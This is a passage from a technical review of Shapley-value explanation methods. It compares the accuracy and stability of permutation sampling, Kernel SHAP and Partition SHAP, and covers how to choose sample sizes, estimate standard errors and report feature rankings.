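Two benchmarks from 2026 report the mean squared error of both methods at equal budgets on trained models. One is part of the PolySHAP paper by Fumagalli and colleagues, and the other comes from the paper on odd estimators, which introduces a method called OddSHAP. The regression in both draws every coalition size equally often, as Leverage SHAP does. It had a lower average error than permutation sampling on all 14 problems in the PolySHAP table and all eight in the OddSHAP table. This table shows how many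 times larger the error of permutation sampling was on five problems that appear in both:

| Problem | Features | PolySHAP paper | OddSHAP paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (DistilBERT) | 14 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Real estate prices | 15 | 3.8 | 16 |
| Synthetic data (IL60) | 60 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Health survey (NHANES) | 79 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Crime rates | 101 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The largest gap in the PolySHAP paper, a factor of 31, was on California housing data with eight features. Part of that gap comes from how the methods sample coalitions rather than from the regression itself. Eight features have only 256 coalitions, and the budget covered well over half of them. The regression method never samples the same coalition twice, so it was close to an exact calculation, while permutation sampling repeats many coalitions.

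For the larger problems, the two papers report different gaps, apparently because of their permutation results. On the health survey, the OddSHAP paper used 5,864 evaluations and the PolySHAP paper 3,174. With the larger budget, the regression's error was about a quarter as large, but the error of permutation sampling was slightly higher. On the crime data, permutation sampling had four times the error despite nearly twice the budget. The models and the explained inputs may differ, or only one paper may have reversed its orderings. Both call the method just "permutation sampling", and the PolySHAP paper cites the 2009 algorithm, which does not use reversal. Since reversing can remove most of the variance, we could infer little about current software from a gap of 1.1 or 1.2 against unreversed orderings.

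The regression in these benchmarks is also more accurate than the one most people run. Musco and Witter found that Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the library's Kernel SHAP. If the same ratio held in these benchmarks, the library's version would lose its advantage on the three largest problems in the PolySHAP column but keep it in the OddSHAP column.

A method can have a lower squared error and still rank features less accurately. On problems with 60 or more features, Fumagalli and colleagues found that PolySHAP did well on squared error, but its rank correlation with the exact scores was clearly lower than that of the simpler methods. They suspect the difference comes mainly from features with small scores.

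The ranking can also depend on whether the methods get equal running time or equal numbers of evaluations. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) uses equal running time, and its players are training examples instead of features. One test measured how well the Shapley values identified training examples with altered target values, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The median was 0.963 for the exact values, 0.962 for permutation sampling and 0.655 for Kernel SHAP. Adding one example to a nearest-neighbor model probably takes little extra computation, which would make long orderings fast to evaluate. This doesn't apply to a black-box model that has to process every masked input from scratch.

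### Additive recovery

Fitting everything together can, however, spread errors to unrelated features, as in the five-feature function described earlier. Permutation sampling avoids this when the features fall into separate groups and no effect involves features from more than one group. In any ordering, the contributions of a group's members then add up to the exact total for that group, because features from other groups do not affect these contributions and the intermediate values cancel, as they do for the overall total. Mayer and Wüthrich call this property additive recovery. They prove it for permutation sampling and show by example that Kernel SHAP lacks it.

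One example has nine features in three separate groups, with exact group totals of 0.398, 3.564 and −0.795. Permutation sampling reproduced all three totals with one ordering and its reverse, which took 18 evaluations. Kernel SHAP used 100 pairs of coalitions, or 200 evaluations, and estimated the third total as −0.940, which is 18 percent too large in absolute value.

Additive recovery does not help divide credit within a group. In the five-feature function, the three features outside the simple two-feature group have exact scores of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, but one permutation pair gives them −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34. Their sum is correct, but the ranking of the last two is reversed.

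Feature D shows the same difference in the running example. Every permutation pair gives D its exact score of 1, while Kernel SHAP gives it 0.25 after the first layer and −2 in the run with an error of 12. D's exact score comes from pairing rather than the group theorem, because D interacts with C.

Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using the property to find which features interact. In the covariance matrix of the scores, the entries for features in separate groups are zero. In practice these entries are noisy estimates, so the analyst has to decide which ones to treat as zero. Features that interact can also have zero covariance. For example, C and D interact, but their covariance is zero because pairing has removed all the variation in D's score.

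### Determinism in a study of text detectors

Most evidence on Partition SHAP comes from comparisons with methods that aren't based on Shapley values. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compares Partition SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to random variations of the input, and Anchor, which produces if-then rules. The study uses them to explain the decisions of three detectors on 305 short documents, with LIME's sample size chosen to match Partition SHAP's running time.

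To measure stability, they explained each document five times and calculated Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Detector | Partition SHAP | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman | 1.000 | 0.204 | 0.135 |
| Guo | 1.000 | 0.179 | 0.316 |
| DetectGPT | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.097 |

Partition SHAP gets perfect scores on two of the three detectors because it is deterministic when the model is. DetectGPT's own output is random, so v(S) changes from run to run, and agreement falls almost to chance. The published average of 0.695 over the three detectors does not show this difference.

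Despite its perfect scores, Partition SHAP probably did not finish dividing the credit among the words. An explanation of DetectGPT took about 415 seconds, at roughly 0.9 seconds per evaluation, which suggests a budget of around 460 evaluations. A complete run on a balanced tree with 64 tokens needs 2,732 evaluations, and the documents had 50 to 150 words. Many words probably received an equal share of their group's credit, and the same share every time.

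Rerunning a deterministic method is an easy test, so Schoenegger and colleagues added others. In one, they replaced a single token, kept only replacements that left the detector's decision unchanged, and compared the explanations of the remaining text. Partition SHAP scored 0.896 and 0.812 on the two deterministic detectors, against 0.478 and 0.439 for LIME. On DetectGPT it did worse than LIME, with 0.081 against 0.265.

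Another test used documents that mixed human-written and machine-written sentences. A method scored a hit if its top-ranked word came from a sentence of the type, human or machine, that the detector had predicted. Partition SHAP scored a hit 69 percent of the time, LIME 55 percent and random scores 57 percent. Partition SHAP's explanations therefore carried information about the detectors. But the test does not measure how close the scores were to Shapley values, or whether permutation sampling would have done better with the same 460 evaluations.

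### Four orderings to save model calls

The number of model calls matters most when each call is slow. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) explained the predictions of four language models on three financial tasks, including bankruptcy and loan repayment. They used the SHAP library's permutation explainer with five background points and set max_evals to 200, which allows four passes with 21 features. They calculated that this takes 440 model calls per prediction, compared with 2,205 for Kernel SHAP, and said they chose permutation sampling because it needs about a fifth as many calls.

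The calculation does not support the choice because it counts only 22 evaluations per pass, enough for a single ordering. The library also walks each ordering in reverse, and the formula used to get four passes from max_evals counts 42 evaluations per pass. ModelOriented counts 43, which brings the total to 860 model calls and the saving to a factor of about 2.6.

The figure for Kernel SHAP also depends on a choice, because it assumes 21², or 441, coalitions and the user sets that number. At the recommended 2,090 coalitions, Kernel SHAP would take 10,450 calls, about twelve times as many as the 860 for permutation sampling. With 172 coalitions, both methods would take 860 calls. The calculation does not give the error of each method at 860 calls, which would be the useful comparison.

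Four passes may still have been enough for AlMarri and colleagues, who used the scores to classify each feature's effect as positive, negative or neutral, not to rank features within single predictions. They correlated each feature's values with its scores over 250 predictions and set the cutoffs at 0.1 and −0.1. Independent sampling errors partly average out over that many predictions. The remaining error pulls the correlations toward zero, so too few passes would make some features look neutral when they are not.

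### The missing three-way comparison

No published study appears to run all three methods on the same models and inputs. Comparisons of just the two sampling methods, as they are ordinarily used, are also scarce. *An in-depth analysis of KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP* (2025) varied Kernel SHAP's sample size, selection of coalitions and regression weights, then compared it with SamplingSHAP on robustness, error and running time over several datasets. The abstract does not state which method performed better.

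SamplingSHAP also differs somewhat from the method that the SHAP library now uses for tables. The library's Sampling explainer handles one feature at a time and picks a single random background row for each draw. The permutation explainer gets contributions for all features from one walk and averages each output over all the background rows, so a result for one explainer may not hold for the other. Hwang and colleagues compared run-to-run differences for Kernel and permutation SHAP on four datasets, but they used a new background sample in each run, so the comparison mixes variation from the background sample with variation from the estimation method.

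The main open question is how Partition SHAP's fixed error compares with the sampling error of the other two methods at realistic budgets. With 16 features, a complete Partition SHAP run on a balanced tree takes 172 evaluations, enough for five permutation pairs. If the model has only weak interactions of order three or higher, both errors will be small. If those interactions are strong, Partition SHAP may be more or less accurate than five pairs, depending on which features interact and where they are in the tree. The four-feature example is too small to answer this question, because its exact calculation takes only 16 evaluations.

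This experiment would require fairly little computation. A model with 16 features has 65,536 coalitions. A researcher could evaluate each one once, store the results, and use them to calculate the exact scores and run every method thousands of times without calling the model again. The researcher could also count how often each method puts the top features in the right order, which squared error does not measure.

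### The advice to prefer permutation sampling for tables

Permutation sampling is the SHAP library's default for tabular data, and Mayer and Wüthrich note that practitioners tend to prefer it to Kernel SHAP. Some of the usual arguments for this preference are stronger than others.

*Permutation SHAP versus Kernel SHAP*, a 2023 post on Michael's and Christian's Blog, argues that Kernel SHAP is only an approximation even when it uses every coalition. The post used R code to calculate both methods exactly. For random forests trained on three features of the iris flower data, the scores were identical up to rounding. The post then added a fourth feature that the model did not use. For trees of depth three or more, Kernel SHAP gave that feature a score of about 0.00004 instead of zero, which the post attributed to correlation between the features.

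The cause was most likely an error in how the same R package calculated the kernel weights, which ModelOriented corrected in July 2025. The error affected only models with interactions of order three or higher, which matches the pattern in the post. Exact Kernel SHAP now gives the same scores as exact permutation SHAP, as the theory requires. The post was also less one-sided than the advice people took from it. It called Kernel SHAP "an excellent way" to explain arbitrary models and warned that permutation estimates become less precise with many features.

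Efficiency is an even weaker reason to choose permutation sampling. With the same number of model evaluations, Kernel SHAP had lower variance in Mayer and Wüthrich's ten-feature test, and a close relative of it had lower error in both benchmarks. No comparison here shows that permutation sampling is more accurate for the same number of evaluations on a table with strong interactions among three or more features. When a model has no such interactions, both paired methods can give exact scores after 2d evaluations, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

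Permutation sampling is unbiased however much computation it uses, its standard errors are easy to calculate from the run itself, and noise in the scores of one group of features does not affect the scores of another. These are good reasons to use it by default, particularly when someone has to defend the score of a single feature. They do not make it the most accurate method for a given amount of computation, and with many features and only a few passes, the difference in accuracy could change which feature ranks first.

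## Measuring stability and choosing the sample size

A default budget takes no account of how strongly a model's features interact or how close their scores are. The same setting can be wasteful for one prediction and much too small for the next. To find out how many evaluations a particular explanation needs, an analyst can work through these steps:

1. Fix the model, the input and the background rows, so that only the choice of coalitions varies between runs. If 2^d evaluations are affordable, calculate the scores exactly and skip the rest.
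2. Decide what matters to the reader: the size of the scores, the top feature, the set of the top k features, or the full order.
3. Run a pilot with a modest budget.
4. Estimate the standard errors of the scores and, if ranks matter, of the gaps between them.
5. Work out from these how large the budget has to be, and extend it.
6. Report the scores with their standard errors, and say which ranks remain uncertain.

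The choice in step 2 can change the required sample size by a large factor. The full order usually needs the most samples, because there must be enough to separate the two closest scores, even if nobody cares about those features.

The pilot has to be large enough to show the scatter at all. In the four-feature example, the risk of a false zero is one in nine with three permutation pairs and about one in 20,000 with ten.

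### Measures of agreement between runs

Suppose an analyst explains the four-feature example three times with permutation sampling, using four pairs of orderings each time:

| | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | A, B, C, D |
| Run 2 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 4 | 1 | C, A, B, D |
| Run 3 | 5.25 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1 | A, C, B, D |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | |

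The standard deviation of feature i's score over R runs is

sᵢ = √( Σ over runs of (score of i in the run − mean score of i)² / (R − 1) )

It estimates the standard error at that budget, which for A, B and C is √(2/4), or 0.71. Three runs come close here by chance, but a few runs usually give only a rough estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the true standard error is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and 0.84 to 1.25 times with fifty.

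Hwang and colleagues instead use the average absolute difference between pairs of runs. For A, the three differences are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, so the average is 1. A single outlying run affects this measure less.

The Euclidean distance compares two whole sets of scores:

distance = √( Σ over features of (score in one run − score in the other)² )

For runs 1 and 2 it is √(0.75² + 0.75² + 1.5²), or 1.84.

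The top-k Jaccard distance considers only which features are among the first k. If T and T′ are the two sets, it is

1 − (number of features in both T and T′) / (number in at least one of them)

The top two features are {A, B} in run 1 and {A, C} in run 2. The two sets share one of the three features they contain in total, so the distance is 2/3. The distance is 1 for k = 1 and 0 for k = 3, so a report should always state k. For k = 3, the only possible values are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and replacing a single feature gives 0.5. Kelodjou and colleagues extended the same idea to a stability score calculated over 20 runs. This score can fall but not rise as runs are added, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

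Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how well two runs agree on the full order of the features. It is the number of feature pairs that the runs put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs. Runs 1 and 2 agree on four pairs and disagree on A–C and B–C, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3.

Kendall's τ treats a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top. Rank-biased overlap gives the top more weight. Let A(ℓ) be the share of features that the two lists have in common in their first ℓ places. Hwang and colleagues calculate

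overlap = (1 − p) × Σ for ℓ = 1 to d of p^(ℓ−1) × A(ℓ) + p^d, with p = 1 − 1/d

For runs 1 and 2, the shares are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1. With p = 0.75, the overlap is 0.66, so the distance is 0.34. The distance is 0.25 if two runs differ only in the order of the first two features and 0.05 if they differ only in the order of the last two, while Kendall's τ is 2/3 in both cases.

All the rank measures also depend on whether a large negative score counts as important. SHAP scores are signed, so an analyst has to choose. Hwang and colleagues rank by absolute value, which suits most explanations.

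### Close in distance, different in the top three

Two runs can be close by one measure and completely different by another. Suppose a model has six features with similar scores:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Run 2 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

No score changes by more than 0.005, and the Euclidean distance is 0.008. But the top three features in run 1 are the bottom three in run 2, so the top-3 Jaccard distance is 1, its maximum. In another model, the top two scores might change from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.33 and 0.17 without any feature changing rank. The Euclidean distance would then be 0.042, about five times as large.

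Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets. They compared pairs of runs against randomly generated scores and rankings. Almost no pair looked unstable by Euclidean distance, but for one neural network, 24 to 49 percent of pairs looked unstable by top-3 Jaccard distance. Euclidean distance is a reasonable measure for someone who uses the sizes of the scores, but a poor one for someone who reads only the top three features.

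### Standard errors from a single run

Repeating the whole explanation many times is expensive, and often unnecessary. In permutation sampling each pair of orderings is already a small independent run, so the sample covariance of the pairs gives the standard errors. Suppose that in a pilot of ten pairs, A is in the middle of the other two three times, B four times and C three times. The results are:

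| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 5.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Standard error | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0 |

Kernel SHAP fits one regression to all its coalitions, so there are no separate score vectors to compare. Covert and Lee create some by cutting the sample into batches of m coalitions and fitting a regression to each batch. Because variance falls in proportion to 1/n, they scale the covariance of the batch scores down to the full sample:

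covariance with n coalitions ≈ (m/n) × covariance between batches

If 2,000 coalitions are split into 20 batches of 100 and a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across batches, the standard error of its score from all 2,000 is 0.05 × √(100/2,000), or 0.011. This needs no extra evaluations because the batches reuse those from the main regression.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, could not get this method to work reliably. When they split 1,000 coalitions into 20 batches of 50, the variance estimates were occasionally wildly wrong. Their real datasets had about 20 features on average, and 50 coalitions are not many for a regression of that size. Larger batches are safer, but the same number of coalitions then gives fewer batches to compare.

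They had better results with the bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the coalitions already evaluated, and refits the regression. After a few hundred repetitions, the standard deviation of the refitted scores estimates the standard error, again without new model calls.

Goldwasser and Hooker also tried a least-squares formula that accounts only for the noise in each v(S), and it agreed with the bootstrap. But they estimated each v(S) from ten random rows, so that noise was probably large. With fixed background rows, v(S) has no noise, and the formula would give a standard error of zero even if sampling different coalitions changed the scores. They justify leaving out the variation between coalitions on the grounds that Kernel SHAP has little bias, but an unbiased estimator can still vary a great deal.

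As Aanes (2026) explains in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, an ordinary bootstrap gives a positive standard error even when the sample includes every coalition, although the scores are then exact and the true standard error is zero. This happens because each resample leaves some coalitions out and repeats others. Aanes proposes a variant in which each coalition appears zero, one or two times in a resample. If the sample contains n of the N possible coalitions, each sampled coalition appears once with probability n/N and is otherwise equally likely to appear zero times or twice. As n approaches N, almost every coalition appears once and the estimated error shrinks to zero.

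Aanes compared the estimates with the scatter over 300 reruns, for a linear model of life expectancy. One of the methods tested was the bootstrap built into the R and Python package for conditional Shapley values described in *shapr* (2025). With five features, its standard errors were sometimes slightly too large. With 16 features and 402 coalitions, they were too small for most features. The new variant matched the reruns well with 16 features but was sometimes slightly too low with five. These results show that bootstrap errors need checking, but they come from one dataset and one simple model, so they don't establish which bootstrap is best.

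Mayer and Wüthrich's central limit theorem is another option for plain random sampling. None of these methods fits the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP exactly, because the library evaluates some layers in full, and how many depends on the budget. The simplest solution is to average R independent runs at the same budget and estimate the standard error of that average as the standard deviation between runs divided by √R. It's worth checking first that the runs use different coalitions, since Hwang and colleagues found that the seed they set for Kernel SHAP had no effect on its coalition sampling.

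### Detecting and forecasting convergence

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the largest standard error is a small fraction t of the range of the scores:

largest standard error / (highest score − lowest score) < t

They suggest t = 0.01. In the ten-pair pilot, the ratio is 0.49/(5.1 − 1), or 0.12. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the same numbers give a forecast of the sample needed:

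required sample = current sample × (current ratio / t)²

For the pilot this comes to about 1,430 pairs, compared with 1,250 using the exact variances and scores. Both figures are far too large for a model with 16 coalitions, so it makes sense to compare a forecast first with the amount of computation an exact calculation would need.

Covert and Lee tested their forecasts with Kernel SHAP on the census data and with two methods that explain a model's behavior over a whole dataset. The forecasts started too high and became more accurate as samples accumulated. The early forecasts may have been too high partly because the rule picks the largest of several uncertain standard errors, which is more likely to be an overestimate, as happened in the pilot.

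Other software has adopted the rule. *SIM-Shapley* (2025), which introduces a faster approximation to Kernel SHAP, uses it with the same ratio. The *shapr* package adds coalitions in batches, estimates the errors by bootstrap and, when explaining many rows, stops once their median ratio is below t. Up to half of the rows can then still have ratios above t, which matters if each explanation is for a decision about a different person.

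The ratio is suitable for judging how stable the sizes of the scores are, but not their ranks. In the example, the ranking needs far less precision than the ratio requires. With many features, the ranking can need more. If 50 scores are spread evenly over their range, neighbors are about 2 percent of the range apart. At t = 0.01, the standard error of the difference between two scores can be 1.4 percent of the range, so many neighbors could still be in the wrong order.

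### Why Partition SHAP's zero is uninformative

Partition SHAP uses randomness only to break ties, so rerunning it with the same tree and background rows normally gives a standard deviation of zero. This standard deviation doesn't measure accuracy. For example, with the tree (AB)(CD), C's score is 1 higher than its Shapley value in every run.

To learn about the accuracy of Partition SHAP, an analyst has to vary what the method holds fixed. Doubling max_evals shows whether the program stopped before it had divided all the credit. Changing the tree, for example by using a different clustering distance or shuffling the features among the leaves, shows how much the scores depend on the grouping.

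If Partition SHAP's scores are meant as Shapley values, the most direct check is to run permutation sampling on a few of the same inputs, with a masker that has no clustering. In the pilot, C's estimate is 3.1 with a standard error of 0.46, so Partition SHAP's score of 4 is about two standard errors away, which would be a reason to look further. With 50 pairs the standard error would be about 0.2, and a difference of 1 would be about five standard errors.

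### Ranks need a test on gaps

Whether one feature ranks above another depends on the gap between their scores, so the relevant standard error is that of the gap:

standard error of (i − j) = √( (variance of i + variance of j − 2 × covariance) / n )

The variances and covariance here are those for a single pair of orderings. For the pilot this gives:

| Gap | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
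| A − C | 2.0 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| C − B | 1.3 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| B − D | 0.8 | 0.49 | 1.6 |

At the usual threshold of 1.96, the pilot establishes that A ranks above C but leaves B's place open.

As calculated earlier, the exact gap between A and C equals two standard errors at six pairs. Six pairs take 48 evaluations, or 38 if the software stores the values of the empty and full coalitions, while enumerating every coalition takes only 16. With six pairs, C ranks above A in about 1 percent of runs and ties with it in another 3 percent. B and C, whose exact scores differ by only 1, are in the wrong order in 11 percent of runs and tied in 12 percent.

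A budget at which the gap equals two standard errors is only just enough. The estimated gap will be too small in about half of all runs, and those runs will fail the test. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the number of pairs has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the gap / gap²

For C and B this is 47 pairs instead of 24. The pilot's estimate of the gap was too large, so an analyst who used its figures would calculate 32 pairs, and the real chance of success with that number is about 64 percent. A generous margin is sensible when a pilot is small.

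### Rankings with a guaranteed error rate

Checking one gap at a time is not enough, because the analyst picks the gap after seeing which feature ranked first, and a ranking involves many gaps at once. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, adapt a test that accounts for both.

One procedure verifies ranks from the top down, testing the highest-ranked feature against every feature below it, then doing the same for the second, and stopping at the first failure. With probability at least 1 − α, all the ranks it has verified are correct. Another procedure tests each of the top k features, for a fixed k, against each feature outside the top k, ignoring the order within the group. When the next-ranked feature is the hardest to separate from the one being tested, the test for a given rank reduces to the rule already used for the pilot, which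 at α = 0.05 requires the gap between the two scores to exceed 1.96 standard errors.

Both procedures assume that the scores are independent. Ignoring the covariance in the pilot would raise the ratio for C and B from 1.6 to 1.94, just short of the threshold. The problem is smaller with more features. When twenty scores have a fixed total and equal variances, their average correlation is only about −0.05. Goldwasser and Hooker considered tests that allow for correlation, but these require an untestable assumption about the order of the true scores.

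The procedures were tested on neural networks for five datasets with 12 to 30 features, with 30 inputs explained 50 times each. The share of runs with a wrong verified rank or set did not exceed α for any input. The most common ranking was counted as correct, and the exact one was not calculated. That seems reasonable for estimators with little or no bias, but it means the test measures stability more than accuracy.

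In tests on the German credit data, the procedure used the 2,088 samples recommended for 20 features. At α = 0.05, it failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. The median number of verified ranks was one, and the maximum was six.

The obvious response is to keep sampling until the test succeeds, but this breaks the guarantee. Each look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. Ten evenly spaced looks raise a nominal 5 percent error rate to about 19 percent. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this:

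- SPRT-SHAP combines Kernel SHAP with a sequential test, which remains valid however often the analyst looks. It compares how probable the data are with and without a real gap, and requires stronger evidence than the ordinary test.
- StableSHAP estimates each feature separately from random orderings. If two features fail the test, it discards their samples and draws new ones, with sample sizes calculated from the gap and the variances.

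For equal sample sizes, StableSHAP's calculation is

draws per feature = 1.96² × (variance of i + variance of j) / gap²

at α = 0.05, plus a margin of perhaps 10 percent. For B and C, whose contributions in one ordering have variances of 8 and 11, it gives 73 draws each.

In the experiments, StableSHAP's highest error rates equaled the limit α: 10 percent at α = 0.1 and 20 percent at α = 0.2. SPRT-SHAP made far fewer errors, but for the order of the top five features it reached a result on only one of the five datasets. For one census prediction, marital status scored so far above the other features that StableSHAP needed only the initial 100 samples for it and used most of its computation on features with closer scores. Ordinary sampling, with the same total computation spread equally over all features, had higher error rates, often above α.

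These results leave out the hardest cases because the tables include only inputs for which the method reached a result in at least 90 percent of runs. If two features have equal Shapley values, no sample size will separate them. In 2024, Kariyappa and colleagues proposed a weaker guarantee that accepts a wrong feature in the top k if its score is within a chosen margin of the right one's. Goldwasser and Hooker consider this tolerance a drawback, but for near-ties it seems more useful than sampling indefinitely to find the right order.

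### A separability measure

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, compare the distributions of scores over many runs. For two features, they plot both distributions and divide the area under both curves by the area under at least one. The separability is one minus this ratio, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If both are normal with standard deviation σ and their means are a distance Δ apart, it is

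separability = (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), with z = Δ/(2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which all pairs among the top k features have a separability of at least 0.9.

The threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.67σ. For independent scores, that is 1.89 standard errors of the gap, so the measure is close to an ordinary 5 percent test. Like the rank tests, it ignores correlation between the scores. In the running example, B and C would count as separated from about 15 pairs on, but their gap reaches two standard errors only at 24 pairs.

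Because k is the largest number that meets the definition, the next feature must overlap with at least one of the top k. In a 1-stable explanation, therefore, the top feature is not clearly separated from the second.

Conti and colleagues took 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets and explained each input 50 times. On two datasets, SHAP scores were practically identical in every run, and separability was always 1. On the other two, where the model was a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74 and 96 percent of inputs. Five runs per input usually gave similar results to 50, though on one dataset the separability came out too high.

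A method can get a perfect result on this measure while being completely wrong, as long as it always returns the same distinct scores. Partition SHAP would get a perfect result because its scores have zero variance. The measure can also separate two features with the same average score if one varies much more than the other. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation about 12 times as large is enough to pass the 0.9 threshold, although neither feature is more important.

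### Control variates

Instead of buying more evaluations, an analyst can sometimes get more precision out of the same ones. Goldwasser and Hooker's 2023 method, ControlSHAP, estimates the scores of a simple approximation to the model alongside those of the model itself, using the same coalitions. The exact scores of the approximation are known or can be calculated closely in advance, so its sampling error is visible. The method then corrects the model's scores for the part of that error they are likely to share:

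corrected score = model estimate − c × (approximation estimate − approximation's exact score)

The best value of c is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the approximation's estimate. If their correlation is ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 81 percent.

The approximation is a Taylor expansion, which describes the model near the input by its slopes and, for the marginal approach, its curvatures. Goldwasser and Hooker explained 40 inputs per dataset 50 times each, with 1,000 coalitions. With Kernel SHAP and the marginal approach, the variance for the five highest-scoring features fell by:

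| | Bank marketing | Breast cancer | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 87% | 3% | 94% |
| Neural network | 25% | 86% | −1% | 80% |
| Random forest | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |

The output of a random forest changes in steps, so it has no slopes and the approximation has to rely on coarse differences. Rankings improved less than variances. For the neural network on the bank data, changes in rank between runs fell by only 8 percent. With the conditional approach, Goldwasser and Hooker reduced the variance for neural networks by 40 to 92 percent.

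For the marginal approach, these gains probably don't carry over to current software, because the experiments drew orderings and coalitions without pairing. A second-order Taylor expansion contains no interactions among three or more features, so paired sampling already estimates its scores exactly. The bracket in the formula is then zero, and the correction has no effect. In the running example, with single orderings, an approximation that includes every effect except the 6-point one would lower the variance of C's score from 11 to 7. Averaging over two such orderings would lower it to 3.5, while averaging over an ordering and its reverse gives 2 without any approximation. Control variates remain promising for the conditional approach, where even a linear approximation can have higher-order interactions.

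### What to report

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of scores over several runs instead of a single result. For one explanation, the standard errors and the number of verified ranks convey most of this in little space. Suppose that after the pilot the analyst makes a fresh run of 50 pairs, which avoids the problem of testing the same data twice:

| | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
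| Score | 4.98 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 1.00 |
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gap to the next, in standard errors | 5.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | |

Every gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the report can give the full order. It should also state the method and software version, the number of pairs or coalitions, the background rows and, for Partition SHAP, the tree. If sampling had stopped after the pilot, the report could have stated only that A ranks first and C ranks above D, with the place of B undecided.

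## Variation that more coalition samples do not remove

The standard errors described so far measure only the variation from sampling coalitions. Scores can also change because of the background rows, randomness in the model's output or retraining, and sampling more coalitions does not reduce this variation. Other settings, such as a clustered background, produce scores that are similar across runs but differ from the ones the analyst wanted.

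### Varying one source at a time

To find the cause, an analyst can hold everything fixed except one source, rerun the explanation and measure the scatter:

1. Send the same masked input to the model twice. If the outputs differ, the model itself is random.
2. Keep the model and the background rows, and change only the coalitions.
3. Evaluate every coalition, or reuse the same ones, and draw new background rows.
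4. Retrain the model and explain the new version with the same rows and coalitions.

If the sources are independent, their variances add up, so the largest one shows where more computation would help.

Suppose the model in the four-feature example outputs 3a + 6abc + 2cd, where all four letters are 1 in the input being explained. If they are all 0 in every background row, the value function is the one used so far. Now suppose that c is 1 in 20 percent of the data, while the other letters stay 0. In those rows, masking C changes nothing, and the scores for A to D are 6, 3, 0 and 2 instead of 5, 2, 3 and 1. The scores for a whole background are the average of the scores for its rows, so the target for the full data is 5.2, 2.2, 2.4 and 1.2.

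A run with 100 random rows and all 16 coalitions has no coalition-sampling error. But if c is 1 in more than 25 of those rows, B ranks above C. This happens in about 9 percent of runs, and the two tie in another 4 percent. Random choice of rows alone gives the gap between B and C a standard error of 0.16. Sampling 50 permutation pairs instead of evaluating every coalition raises the standard error to 0.32. With 200 pairs it is 0.21, and adding more pairs cannot bring it below 0.16.

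An analyst can estimate this part of the error without extra model calls. Covert and Lee point out that, for games with random outcomes, computing Shapley values from the average outcome gives the same result as computing them for each outcome and then averaging. The analyst can therefore split 100 rows into ten batches of ten and explain the prediction once per batch, using the same coalitions each time. The mean of the ten sets of scores equals the result from all 100 rows, and the standard deviation between batches divided by √10 estimates the standard error of that mean. This works for permutation sampling and for Kernel SHAP without feature selection.

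### Five explanations of the same prediction

Hwang and colleagues use the term explanation multiplicity for substantially different explanations of one prediction by one method. They trained five types of model on four tabular datasets: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. They then explained each test prediction five times with 100 background rows, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. For Kernel SHAP with random rows and FT-Transformer, the set of the top three features differed as follows:

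| Dataset | Features | Coalitions evaluated | Pairs of runs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 1,024 of 65,536 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | all 256 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | all 256 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | all 1,024 | 49% |

To judge whether a difference is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with random variation. For rankings, they randomly disturbed one order so that each additional pair of swapped features multiplied an order's probability by a value between 0.3 and 0.5. They calculated the average distance between two such rankings across that range of values and used the lowest average as the threshold. For Euclidean distance, they divided a total score of 0.4 randomly among the features.

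These thresholds are less informative than they sound. The top-three threshold is below the smallest possible nonzero distance, so any change in the set exceeds it, and the percentages in the table would be the same without calibration. The Euclidean threshold is very lenient. It is about 0.125 on Give Me Some Credit by their formula, while scores from 100 random rows were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from those for the full background, so it is unsurprising that almost no pair of runs exceeded it.

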